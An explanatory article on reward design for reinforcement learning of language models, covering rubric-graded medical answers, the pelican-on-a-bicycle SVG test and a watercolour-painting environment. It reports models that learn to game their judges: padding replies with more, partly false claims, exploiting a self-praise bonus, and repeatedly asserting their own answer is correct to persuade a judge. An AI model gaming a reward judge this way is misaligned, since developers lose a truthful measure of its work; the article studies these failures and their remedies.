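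GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the gains could come from learning what this judge scores highly. Training on science rubrics also improved results by up to 7% in relative terms on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that can be scored without a judge.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether such gains persist when other models judge the replies. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with generated rubrics, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in another. A panel of three leading models then graded the same replies against the same rubrics.

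Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly counted as met and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, only implied the required point, or made a related point instead.

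HealthBench scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, followed a similar pattern. When the model was trained with the weaker judge, its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the stronger training judge, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. The gains from training with the stronger judge therefore held under a different judge and on criteria written by doctors.

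But a reply can meet more criteria without being better. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare replies from before and after training with the stronger judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. These are their average ratings, out of 7, without the rubric:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
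|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average reply had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the points were for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, and only 9% were for avoiding errors or other faults. The model's rate of meeting the criteria for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, but it got slightly worse at avoiding faults.

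The comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the decline because the judges were instructed to penalise padding and to prefer a short, accurate reply to a long list with several errors. This puts a model that has learned to write long lists at a disadvantage. The judges were also all language models. Mahmoud and colleagues had checked them against medical experts on about 3,200 decisions about single criteria, and each judge reached a macro F1 of about 0.80. No doctors compared the replies from before and after training, so it is unclear which model they would prefer.

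The decline was smaller on HealthBench conversations. Judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 407 of the 718 comparisons with a clear winner, and the average overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The conversations themselves are a more likely reason for the smaller decline than HealthBench's rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the points for avoiding faults, but that can't explain the difference, because the model had not trained on them and the judges in this comparison did not see them.

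Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, saw a similar decline when they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on the hardest HealthBench conversations. The model's score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, reaching 72%. Late in training, the replies consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

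Real judges have many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added biases deliberately. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and another dataset, with a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as certain words or praise of its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature was already common in good answers, because ordinary training also reinforced it. Training without a bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

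### Proposed remedies

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy, but the one Yang and colleagues used for evaluation costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. A cheaper option is to stop training before the decline. The training judge's score can't show when to stop because it keeps rising, so Mahmoud and colleagues used the model's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, sampled some replies, and measured how much less likely the model was to write those replies without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the model is learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

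Yang and colleagues instead made the rubric less predictable with rubric dropout, which ignores a random part of each rubric at every step. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a reward only some of the time. The method grades all attempts in a group on the same remaining criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparison fair.

Ignoring about half the criteria, a method called dropout, raised the stronger judge's average score for steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. A variant that drops similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate can't keep rewarding the same exploit, did somewhat better. But the peak HealthBench score was 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it. Dropout mainly slows the decline, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from it. Each setting had only one run.

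Another approach is to penalise length directly. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations with clinicians, adjusts its scores for length. This penalty discourages padding but not short, confident errors.

Developers can also reserve a judge for questions that nothing better can score. *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose a scorer for each question, such as a program for maths or a reward model for conversation. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained with GPT-5 as the only judge, its average reply grew from 153 to 203 tokens, while with chosen scorers it shrank to 142. The chosen scorers also gave better results on average across maths, code, translation and chat, but the model's chat score fell from 69.0 before training to 67.0. Choosing a scorer helps most when a program can check the answer, which is rarely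 possible for health advice.

### The probability of "yes" as a reward

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, do without both rubrics and known answers. After the model solves a problem, a judge model reads the solution and a general question, such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability $p$ that the judge would answer "Yes":

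$$r=\log p(\text{Yes}\mid\text{problem, solution, question}).$$

Using the logarithm of the judge's probability of saying "Yes" as the reward gives more information than a yes-or-no verdict. If that probability is 90% for one solution and 60% for another, both count as correct in a yes-or-no check, but their rewards are −0.11 and −0.51. Doubling the probability always adds the same amount to the logarithm, so going from 1% to 2% raises the reward as much as going from 50% to 100%.

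Rentschler and Roberts tested the method on GSM8K, where they could compare it with rewards based on the known answers. With Qwen3-4B-Base as its own judge, the model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with known answers. However, the comparison did not include random or format-only rewards, which can also raise Qwen models' maths scores.

With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its answer and to write that the "only logical conclusion" was that the answer was correct. Averaging the rewards from four different judges did not prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that persuaded most of them. Showing the judge the correct answer for 10% of the problems kept accuracy stable, and showing it for just 1% prevented most of the decline. Doctors' grades on a small share of replies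 might serve the same purpose in health training, but these experiments tested only maths.

The method can also reward qualities that have no answer key. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model to answer questions about short texts and asked the judge whether the text supported each answer. Adding this reward to a reward for correct answers raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a test where the text contradicts common knowledge. But accuracy on ordinary questions about texts fell from 62.1% to 57.0%.

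### What a list can capture

Supporters of rubrics argue that breaking expert judgement into parts makes it possible to check. *Health-SCORE* (2026) says that rubrics allow more nuanced assessment because their criteria can cover safety, relevance and completeness separately. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that rubrics make it possible to check quality where no other test exists. Gunjal and colleagues found some evidence for this. They made slightly worse versions of about 3,000 answers that doctors had approved, and asked judge models of various sizes to rate both versions. Every judge identified the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most.

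Mahmoud and colleagues argue that experts can list what a good answer should include, but not all the ways it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. One of their side experiments supports this. When they gave the untrained model the rubric along with the question, the panel's score for its replies rose from 0.25 to 0.75, well above any score it reached through training with GPT-4o-mini. The model could already write most of what the rubric required and mainly needed to know which points to include. Part of a doctor's skill is choosing those points for a particular patient, but a model can avoid that choice by including everything.

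More negative criteria would help with the faults that doctors can predict. For faults they can't predict, a judge could read the rubric and then give an overall mark, as in the better of Gunjal and colleagues' two methods. But the reward would again depend on an opinion that is hard to check. Even a complete list would not settle every case, because doctors often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion that they helped to write.

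## The pelican on a bicycle: from looking to scoring

In October 2024, the software developer Simon Willison gave 16 models the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" and published the pictures without a rubric or scores. This became one of the best-known tests of language models. Willison (2024) explains in *Pelicans on a bicycle* that he chose the prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that the models' training data contained no SVG files of one on a bicycle.

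A pelican on a bicycle is a difficult subject. In his June 2025 talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison points out that most people can't remember how a bicycle frame fits together, and that pelicans are hard to draw and the wrong shape for cycling. A language model also has to work out every coordinate without seeing the picture.

OpenEnv now includes an environment that scores these drawings with code and a judge model. When its developers trained a small model on it, the model learned to draw something like a bicycle but did not learn to draw a bird.

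### What a person sees

In 2024, Willison described a picture by Claude 3.5 Sonnet as two circles joined by a triangle, with a grey oval for the pelican's body and a beak like a yellow banana. The best models now get the main parts right, so he looks for finer faults. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra drew much better pelicans than GPT-5.6, but did not reliably put the legs on both sides of the frame below its highest reasoning effort. In October 2026, he praised the beak, frame and foot position in a picture by Kimi K3.1 Pro, but noticed both legs were on the same side.

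A person can spot such faults without listing them beforehand. Willison never assigned them points, though, so his test has no rule for deciding whether a missing pouch is worse than a misplaced leg, or by how much. A viewer can still say which of two models drew the better pelican, but training requires a score for every drawing. Even a short run of 80 updates with eight drawings each would produce 640 pictures, and someone would have to score them all by the same standard.

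Willison once scored the pictures numerically. By June 2025 he had about 30 pelican pictures, and he had GPT-4.1 Mini choose the better one in 500 pairs, which cost 18 cents. He used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and the strength of their opponents. These ratings ranked the models by pictures they had already drawn, and a new drawing has no rating until it is compared with others.

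Willison (2026), in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, writes that the quality of the pictures matched the models' general quality surprisingly well for the first year, but that by July 2026 this connection was "mostly severed". GLM-5.2 drew better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, although he doesn't consider it as strong a model as Fable. The test also doesn't measure how reliably a model uses tools in long conversations, which he thinks matters most for current models.

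Willison still runs the prompt because it makes him try each new model and gives him something to share. It also gives a rough idea of what the model costs. Kimi K3 used 13,241 tokens for reasoning and 3,417 for its answer, which cost 25 cents in total. Comparisons within a model family and between effort levels are still informative. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) reports paying 10 cents for a picture at the lowest effort level and $3.30 for one at the highest, which was the best pelican he had seen from an Anthropic model.

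Finally, the test shows that a model can write valid SVG and has a basic sense of space. Willison says this matters more for the small models that run on his laptop, and small models are also the ones individual developers can afford to train.

### Three layers of scoring

OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment* combines six animals and five vehicles into 30 tasks, with the pelican and bicycle as the default. Each episode has one `reset` and one `step`. In pseudo-code:

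```
class AnimalOnVehicle:
    def reset():
        return prompt

    def step(reply):
        svg = find_svg(reply)
        if not passes_gate(svg):
            return "", 0, True
        structure = geometry_score(svg)
        picture = render(svg)
        caption = judge(picture, "What is this?")
        answers = judge(picture, checklist)
        semantic = combine(caption, answers)
        return "", 0.35 * structure + 0.65 * semantic, True
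```

The gate rejects replies that aren't honest attempts to draw. It gives a score of zero if the reply has no SVG code, the code doesn't render, the canvas is blank, shapes are outside the canvas, or the drawing has too few or too many elements. It also records the reason for each zero. A reply that the harness cut off gets a different reason code from one in which the model drew nothing, because a cutoff may only mean that the length limit is too low.

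Two of the gate's rules block cheats that could fool a judge model. SVG code can contain an ordinary image file, so a model could insert a finished picture of a pelican instead of drawing one, and only the source code would reveal it. The other cheat, which also fooled CLIP, is to write the request on the canvas. The gate checks for words that fit the task, so for an axolotl on a scooter it looks for "axolotl", "salamander", "scooter" and "kick scooter".

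Ran and colleagues show why a scorer may need to ban such text outright. In one experiment, they replaced their usual rubric with a stricter one and added a penalty for text that hinted at the request. The model increasingly wrote the requested word inside its drawings anyway. It scored 0.536 on a separate evaluation rubric, compared with 0.693 after training with the usual rubric.

The second layer measures geometry. It reads the shapes from the code and rescales their coordinates to the canvas, so the units the model chose don't matter. Seven checks then ask whether:

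- the drawing has the right number of wheels
- the wheels are similar in size
- they are level
- they are a sensible distance apart
- something connects them
- there is a rider
- the rider's size suits the distance between the wheels

These checks cover questions that need only arithmetic, which code can do for free and more reliably than a judge model. They can't determine whether a drawing shows a pelican or a capybara.

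The third layer is a vision-language model, by default Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It first captions the picture without being told the task. The caption comes first because a question can suggest its own answer. In one of OpenEnv's tests, the judge answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a pelican riding a bicycle, but called the same picture "a cartoon duck" when asked to describe it. *VaPR* (2025) found that several vision-language models, including versions of Qwen2.5-VL, tended to answer "yes" even when the right answer was "no".

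The judge then answers yes-or-no questions about separate features. For a pelican these are a long beak and a throat pouch, and for a bicycle they are two wheels of similar size, a frame joining them, and handlebars. OpenEnv's developers chose this format because answers about single features are easier to reproduce than a mark out of ten. But a judge that leans towards "yes" could still inflate this part of the score.

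The judge also decides whether the animal is riding the vehicle. A "no" removes 75% of the semantic score. If a drawing has perfect geometry and every other feature, it therefore gets

$$0.35\times1+0.65\times0.25\approx0.51.$$

The developers chose 75% instead of 100% because judge models are least reliable when judging how objects are arranged. One mistaken "no" can still reduce a perfect drawing's reward by almost half.

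The layers run in order of how much compute they need, starting with the least, because each drawing that reaches the judge requires two calls to a large model. The gate comes first, so scoring a model that mostly produces broken code takes little compute. The gate also has to inspect the source before the judge sees the picture, because the judge can't recognise an inserted image from the pixels.

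### When the judge doesn't answer

A call to the judge can fail because of a network fault or a timeout. The environment gives geometry the full weight when a developer has turned the judge off, but it should not do so after a failed call. A drawing with perfect geometry and a semantic score of 0.2 gets a reward of $0.35+0.13=0.48$ when the judge works. If geometry took the full weight after a failed call, the same drawing would get a reward of 1, and a model could be rewarded for learning to write drawings that crash the judge.

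When a call to the judge fails, OpenEnv instead leaves the semantic score at zero and marks the result as not judged. The training software can then retry the call or drop the attempt. If it does neither, and one call fails in a group of eight drawings that all deserve 0.8, that drawing gets 0.35 and the model learns to avoid a drawing as good as the rest.

### Two wheels, a bar and a blob

The seven geometric checks can all pass without any animal in the picture. This code draws two equal circles at the same height, a line between them and an ellipse above:

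```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <circle cx="25" cy="70" r="15"/>
  <circle cx="75" cy="70" r="15"/>
  <line x1="25" y1="70" x2="75" y2="70" stroke="black"/>
  <ellipse cx="50" cy="42" rx="14" ry="10"/>
</svg>
```

According to OpenEnv, a drawing of this kind gets full marks for geometry. With the judge off, geometry is the whole reward, so the drawing gets 1.0. With the judge on, the reward is $0.35\times1+0.65\times0=0.35$ if the judge recognises neither the animal nor the vehicle.

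The developers made four GRPO runs of 80 steps each, three with the judge off and one with it on. All four used only the pelican prompt. The reward rose during training every time. To find out what the model had learned, the developers generated 24 new drawings before and after training and scored them with the judge on. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters:

| | Untrained (five tests) | Trained, judge off (two runs) | Trained, judge on (one run) |
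|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry score | 0.374 ± 0.064 | 0.619 and 0.643 | 0.321 |
| Semantic score | 0.0049 ± 0.0042 | 0.0075 and 0.0139 | 0.0023 |
| Rejected by the gate, out of 24 | 3 to 13 | 1 and 2 | 11 |

Training on geometry alone raised the geometry score by about four times the spread between the untrained tests. The semantic score stayed close to zero, and the judge's output never described the pelican as riding the bicycle. In one run, the word "bird" appeared in one caption before training and in none afterwards.

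Part of the improvement came from writing SVG that works. In the same run, the number of drawings without any detectable structure fell from 9 to 2. If that run started at the average score of 0.374, the other 15 drawings averaged about 0.60. Having 22 such drawings instead of 15, at that same average, would have raised the overall average to about 0.55. That increase accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain, and the rest came from better geometry.

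The 24 drawings were new, but the model had trained on the same prompt, so the results don't show whether it could also draw a hedgehog on a skateboard. The environment has a setting that leaves out the pelican and bicycle, which would make this easy to test.

OpenEnv calls the geometry score "an insufficient proxy" and says that the model did not subvert its objective. With the judge off, nothing in the reward depended on a bird, so the model learned what the reward measured. Inserting a finished image would be a different failure, because it would deceive a judge meant to score a drawing. A gate can block an inserted image but cannot fix the geometry score, which needs an additional term that depends on the animal.

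### Why the judge did not help

The judge supplies such a term, but the model trained with it didn't improve at geometry or birds. OpenEnv's explanation starts with the semantic score, which was above zero for only two of 24 drawings by the untrained model. If the score is zero for all eight drawings in a group, it can't affect GRPO's advantages, whatever its weight.

At a rate of two in 24, about half of all groups of eight would contain at least one drawing with a semantic score above zero. But the highest score in one test without training was only 0.045, which adds 0.03 to the reward. Differences in geometry can change the reward by ten times as much, so semantic scores this small are unlikely to teach a model much about pelicans.

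This explains why the model did not learn to draw a bird, but not why its geometry failed to improve. OpenEnv attributes that to dilution, because turning on the judge lowers the weight of geometry from 1 to 0.35. But standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels such a factor, as it did with the action penalties in the geography game. Dilution could therefore matter only if the run omitted that division, or if the few semantic scores above zero added enough noise. The failure may also have been bad luck, since there was only one run of 80 steps.

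Either way, a developer should measure how often a judge scores the untrained model's outputs above zero before using that judge in training. The judge in this run scored 138 of 139 drawings by frontier models above zero. The Agentic AI Foundation similarly concludes from the run that a more elaborate scorer isn't enough unless its feedback helps the model learn.

Judged rewards can work for small models that start from a higher level. Ran and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and raised its drawing scores from 0.372 to 0.561 on illustrations and from 0.338 to 0.559 on icons. Their judge also scored each item on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, so a slightly better drawing could earn a slightly higher reward. The two projects used different models, prompts and scorers, so comparing them doesn't show which difference mattered most.

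Ran and colleagues also tested their larger model, based on Qwen3-8B, by showing its drawings and the original model's to people who did not know which model had drawn each one. On 150 prompts, people preferred the trained model's drawing 122 times and the original's 14 times, with 14 ties, so the improvement was not limited to the judge's scores.

Comparing drawings in pairs, as Willison did for his ranking, might also give weaker models a training signal, because one of eight bad pelicans can still be better than the rest. Each group of eight has 28 pairs, so 80 groups would need 2,240 comparisons, costing about 81 cents at the price Willison paid. But the judge might score equally bad drawings differently, and GRPO would train the model on those differences.

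Some evidence suggests that judges do this. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people and three vision-language models compare 60 pairs of generated images for how strongly they expressed a value. Most people considered the two images about the same in 30 pairs, while most of the models did so in only five.

### Correct drawings misread

Some low scores came from mistakes in the geometry code. At first, the code looked for wheels by finding the largest round shape. If a model drew a pelican with a round body bigger than the wheels, the code treated the body as a wheel and discarded the real wheels. The corrected version looks for a row of round shapes that are similar in size and at a similar height, and prefers the lowest row.

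The other mistake involved a common way of avoiding repetition in SVG. A model can define a wheel once and then place it twice:

```
<defs>
  <circle id="wheel" r="15"/>
</defs>
<use href="#wheel" x="25" y="70"/>
<use href="#wheel" x="75" y="70"/>
```

The picture shows two wheels, but the code ignored both copies and counted the invisible definition as a wheel in the corner of the canvas. Fixing this raised the scores of three drawings in a sweep of all 30 tasks. The geometry score of a capybara on a unicycle rose from 0.333 to 1.

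Both mistakes resemble those of the maths checkers that rejected correct answers in unusual notation. In training, the model would have learned from them to draw small riders and to write out every wheel separately. The average scores did not reveal either mistake. The developers found both by looking at the lowest-scoring drawings, so the automatic scorer still depended on a person checking its results.

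Tests on real drawings also revealed two mistakes that did not appear in the developers' own examples. One check rejected legitimate drawings made of filled shapes, and the code scored unicycles as if they should have two wheels.

### Judges with different eyes

The choice of judge was the largest source of noise that OpenEnv's developers found. For one drawing, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave a semantic score of 0.639 and Qwen3-VL-30B gave 0.875. Because the semantic score has a weight of 0.65, this difference changes the reward by 0.15. A published score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

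Each judge can still be very consistent. When the developers scored the same drawing eight times with one judge, they got the same score and caption every time. Over longer periods, one answer on the checklist sometimes changed, which moved the reward by about 0.04. But a judge can also make the same mistake every time, and repeating the test would not reveal it.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate either. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, pairs of models agreed on 74% of the comparisons and pairs of people on 54%. But the models' majority verdict agreed with the people's only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The models' main error was failing to recognise ties. When most people preferred one image, the models chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

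Those were generated images, not SVG drawings. *SketchVLM* (2026) is somewhat closer, since people and a judge model rated sketches that models drew on top of images. The people were highly consistent with one another, but the judge agreed with them only moderately.

The best result for SVG comes from Ran and colleagues, who collected human ratings of 900 drawings. Their rubric-based judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the human ratings, compared with 0.55 for CLIP. However, the drawings came from Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, which differ greatly in ability. GRPO requires ranking eight attempts by the same model, which is harder than telling a strong model's drawing from a weak one's.

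For the strongest models, the geometry score no longer distinguishes between drawings. Of 139 pelicans by seven frontier models, 136 had perfect geometry and 47 scored a perfect 1 overall, though a person can still tell drawings with full marks apart. Neither the geometric checks nor the bicycle and pelican features cover the finer faults that Willison notices, such as feet that don't touch the pedals or legs that are both on the same side of the frame. OpenEnv considers the task saturated and, like Willison, advises against using it to rank models.

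### Do laboratories train on the pelican?

The test became so well known that people often ask Willison whether AI companies train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), he answers that they would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles and see much worse pictures. He also quotes an OpenAI employee's denial. In April 2026, a small Qwen model drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, which made him slightly suspicious. He then tried a secret prompt, a flamingo on a unicycle, and concluded that the Qwen model had probably not been trained for the test. He could not use that prompt as a secret test again.

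In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) made the same comparison systematically. Eight animals and six vehicles give 48 combinations. Seven models from different companies drew each combination three times, producing 1,008 pictures. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

Pelicans came sixth among the eight animals and bicycles fifth among the six vehicles. The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of 48. But a company could train on a difficult subject and still draw it worse than an easy one, so Castillo used a regression to allow for difficulty. In simplified notation, the model is

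$$\text{score}=\lambda_{\text{lab}}+\delta_{\text{animal, vehicle}}+\beta^{P}_{\text{lab}}P+\beta^{B}_{\text{lab}}B+\beta^{PB}_{\text{lab}}PB+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the company's general level, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the combination, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. $P$ is 1 if the animal is a pelican, $B$ is 1 if the vehicle is a bicycle, and each is 0 otherwise. The three $\beta$ terms measure how much better a company does on pelicans, on bicycles and on the exact combination than we would expect from its other drawings.

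Suppose the average company scores 4.0 overall and 3.5 for pelicans on bicycles. A company that scores 4.3 overall should get about 3.8 for pelicans on bicycles. If it instead gets 4.4 for them, and its other pelicans and bicycles are no better than expected, $\beta^{PB}$ is about 0.6.

Castillo found little evidence of special training:

| Advantage on | Lowest and highest estimates | Strongest evidence of a boost |
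|---|---|---|
| Pelicans | −0.11 to +0.14 | None (smallest p-value 0.25) |
| Bicycles | −0.18 to +0.27 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, +0.27 (p = 0.022) |
| Pelicans on bicycles | Highest +0.35 | GLM-5.2, +0.35 (p = 0.12) |

Only Gemini's result for bicycles passes the usual threshold of 0.05. With seven companies and three effects, there were 21 tests, and chance alone would produce about one such result. A standard correction for multiple tests lowers the threshold to about 0.002, which the Gemini result doesn't meet.

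Castillo also looked for signs of a memorised picture. The pelican on a bicycle was the only combination that faced right in all 21 pictures. But two other combinations faced right in 20 out of 21, as did 81% of all bicycle pictures and 78% of all pelican pictures. Suns, scarves and baskets did not distinguish the pelican on a bicycle either, because other combinations had their own recurring details.

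The test could have missed a modest boost. Castillo gives the average margin of error as about 0.6 points on the five-point scale, and there were only three drawings of the famous combination per company. All the scores came from one judge, and Castillo did not check whether it would give the same ratings again. Any bias the judge had toward one company's style would do little harm, since it would raise that company's scores for all 48 combinations.

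The regression also can't detect a boost shared by all seven companies, because it compares each company with the average. If all seven had trained on the pelican to the same extent, the boost would become part of $\delta$ and make the combination look easier than it is. The low ranking of pelicans and bicycles makes a large shared boost unlikely.

The study also could not detect training on SVG in general, or on animals with vehicles, because either would improve the whole grid and look the same as a better model. Google is the company most likely to have trained this way. In an October 2026 entry in his *pelican-riding-a-bicycle* archive, Willison writes that it is the only company where he knows staff have invested in SVG specifically. Prompts from outside the grid could help distinguish general drawing skill from practice on animals with vehicles. Willison has tried one such prompt on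 Gemini 4 Argon, asking for an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars.

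## Watercolours scored by one person's taste

Code and a checklist can partly score a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, because it needs a beak and two wheels. A good watercolour is much harder to define, and two people can disagree about one without either being wrong. *Training AI to Paint with Code* (Narreddi, 2026) describes how the designer Surya Narreddi, with two collaborators, used reinforcement learning to teach a language model to paint flowers he liked. His August 2026 video of later, more elaborate paintings drew more than 1.5 million views.

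Narreddi has not published his code, but Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, rebuilt the method and released the environment, the paintings and the trained models. He describes the work in Hugging Face's *Training a coding model to paint watercolours with TRL and OpenEnv* (2026). Both projects turned taste into a score by having a judge model compare each new painting with ones a person had already picked.

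### Painting with ten functions

Each episode has one `reset` and one `step`. `reset` returns a prompt for a picture of a peach hibiscus, and the model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, replies with a JavaScript program of about 150 lines. A web browser on a server runs the program and saves the picture for scoring, but the model never sees it.

The program uses p5.brush, a library by Alejandro Campos Uribe that simulates paint. Colour bleeds past the edges of a shape, and the paper has a texture. This fragment paints a pale peach disc with a smaller, stronger one on top:

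```
brush.noStroke();
brush.fillBleed(0.25);
brush.fill("#f4a582", 80);
brush.circle(300, 300, 60);
brush.fill("#e0705a", 160);
brush.circle(300, 300, 35);
```

`fillBleed` sets how far the paint runs, and the second value in `fill` sets the paint's opacity. Narreddi chose code because a person can edit it. With an ordinary image generator, he could only reword the prompt and try again.

p5.brush has 47 functions, and the prompt permits ten. Four draw shapes (`circle`, `beginShape`, `vertex` and `endShape`) and four control the paint (`fill`, `noFill`, `fillBleed` and `fillTexture`). The other two are `noStroke`, which turns off outlines, and `scaleBrushes`. Lines, hatching and custom brushes would spoil the watercolour look.

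The prompt lists these functions without explaining them, because a long manual led the model to invent functions that don't exist. Narreddi arrived at the bare list after 200 rounds of GEPA. Paniego added one piece of advice, to paint each petal two or three times, with a smaller and more opaque pass inside the first. This advice made the flowers much more colourful.

A gate checks that the program runs, paints with p5.brush and puts enough paint on the canvas. It also rejects attempts to trick the scorer, such as writing words in the picture.

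### Nine scores that measured the same thing

Narreddi's first reward was a weighted sum of nine measures. Judge models scored five of them: following the prompt, recognisability, aesthetics, technique and depth. These five had 48% of the weight, and code length had 32%. HPSv3, a model that predicts which images people prefer, had 10%, and two checks on the code shared the remaining 10%. The reward levelled off at about 0.65, and every painting was a flat, clip-art flower with five rounded petals.

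The five judge scores correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they acted almost like a single score. The length score stopped varying by step 30, so it no longer affected GRPO's advantages. HPSv3 still distinguished between paintings, but it had only a tenth of the weight.

The judges' 0-to-10 scale was also a problem, because nearly every painting got a mark close to 0. Narreddi therefore had the judge pick which of two pictures was the better hibiscus watercolour, which it did more reliably. For the comparison pictures, he rated 1,664 generated images as "love", "okay" or "nope" and used the 117 he loved. Each painting's score was the share of comparisons it won.

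When this score replaced the five old ones, training reached 0.65 three times as fast, and the score kept rising. The programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. But the two 0.65s come from different formulas, so the faster rise doesn't show that the paintings were better.

### One person's taste and the average taste

Paniego built a new pool of opponents. Four open-weight models wrote p5.brush programs based on photographs of real hibiscus flowers, and a vision model criticised their work over three rounds of revision. Paniego then rated the final paintings one at a time and kept 178, in two tiers, "love" and "okay". Later rounds produced better paintings, so he would first try letting the trained model see and correct its own work, as RefineSVG does.

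The pool contains nothing by human painters, because very little human work in p5.brush comes with its code.

At each training step, the environment draws two paintings from each tier, and all eight attempts in the group are judged against the same four paintings. Paniego included the "okay" tier so that a weak model could sometimes win. A win against either tier counts the same. The judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, also receives a description of what to look for, such as translucent washes and soft edges.

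The judge sees each pair in both orders, which makes eight comparisons per painting. If it always chose the picture it saw first, every painting would win exactly half its comparisons, so this bias could not favour one painting over another. In two tests of 40 paintings each, the untrained model won about 30% of its comparisons. The model therefore had far more to learn from than the small model in the pelican experiment, whose drawings nearly all got zero from the judge.

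The average taste comes from HPSv3, a model that scores images. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained it on 1.17 million choices between pairs of images generated from the same prompt. Some were choices users of the image generator Midjourney had made for themselves. For the rest, 9 to 19 people judged each pair, after passing a test based on the choices of 20 professional artists. HPSv3 uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it predicts a bell curve of possible scores for each image instead of a single score, to allow for uncertain judgments.

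On its own test set, HPSv3 matched people's choices 76.9% of the time, while CLIP matched them 48.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. But apart from the Midjourney choices, Ma and colleagues trained HPSv3 only on pairs where the annotators strongly agreed. It therefore learned mainly from cases where people's tastes hardly differ, so it is a poor guide to what is distinctive about one person's taste.

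Following Narreddi, Paniego combined four terms:

$$R=0.05\,g+0.05\,\ell+0.60\,w+0.30\,h.$$

Here $g$ is 1 if the painting passes the gate, $\ell$ is a length score that mildly favours longer programs, $w$ is the share of comparisons won, and $h$ is the HPSv3 score, rescaled between 0 and 1.

Suppose a painting passes the gate and gets full marks for length. It beats two of its opponents in both orders, beats the third in one order and loses to the fourth, so $w=5/8=0.625$. If $h=0.8$, the reward is

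$$0.05+0.05+0.60\times0.625+0.30\times0.8=0.715.$$

The gate matters more than its weight of 0.05 suggests, because a program that doesn't run produces no picture and so earns nothing from the judge or HPSv3 either.

### Flat curves and trainer settings

The model learned nothing in Paniego's early runs. He changed the pool, removed random variation from the renderer and turned off the pairwise judge, but the reward stayed flat each time. He then tried a much simpler task without a browser or judges, and found that the learning rate was too low. For the first successful painting run, he raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and kept it constant after a short warm-up. In earlier runs, it had fallen steadily and lost most of its value by the middle of the run.

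The run also fixed the LoRA adapter, which had reached only ten of the model's forty layers because Paniego's list of parts to train was meant for a different architecture.

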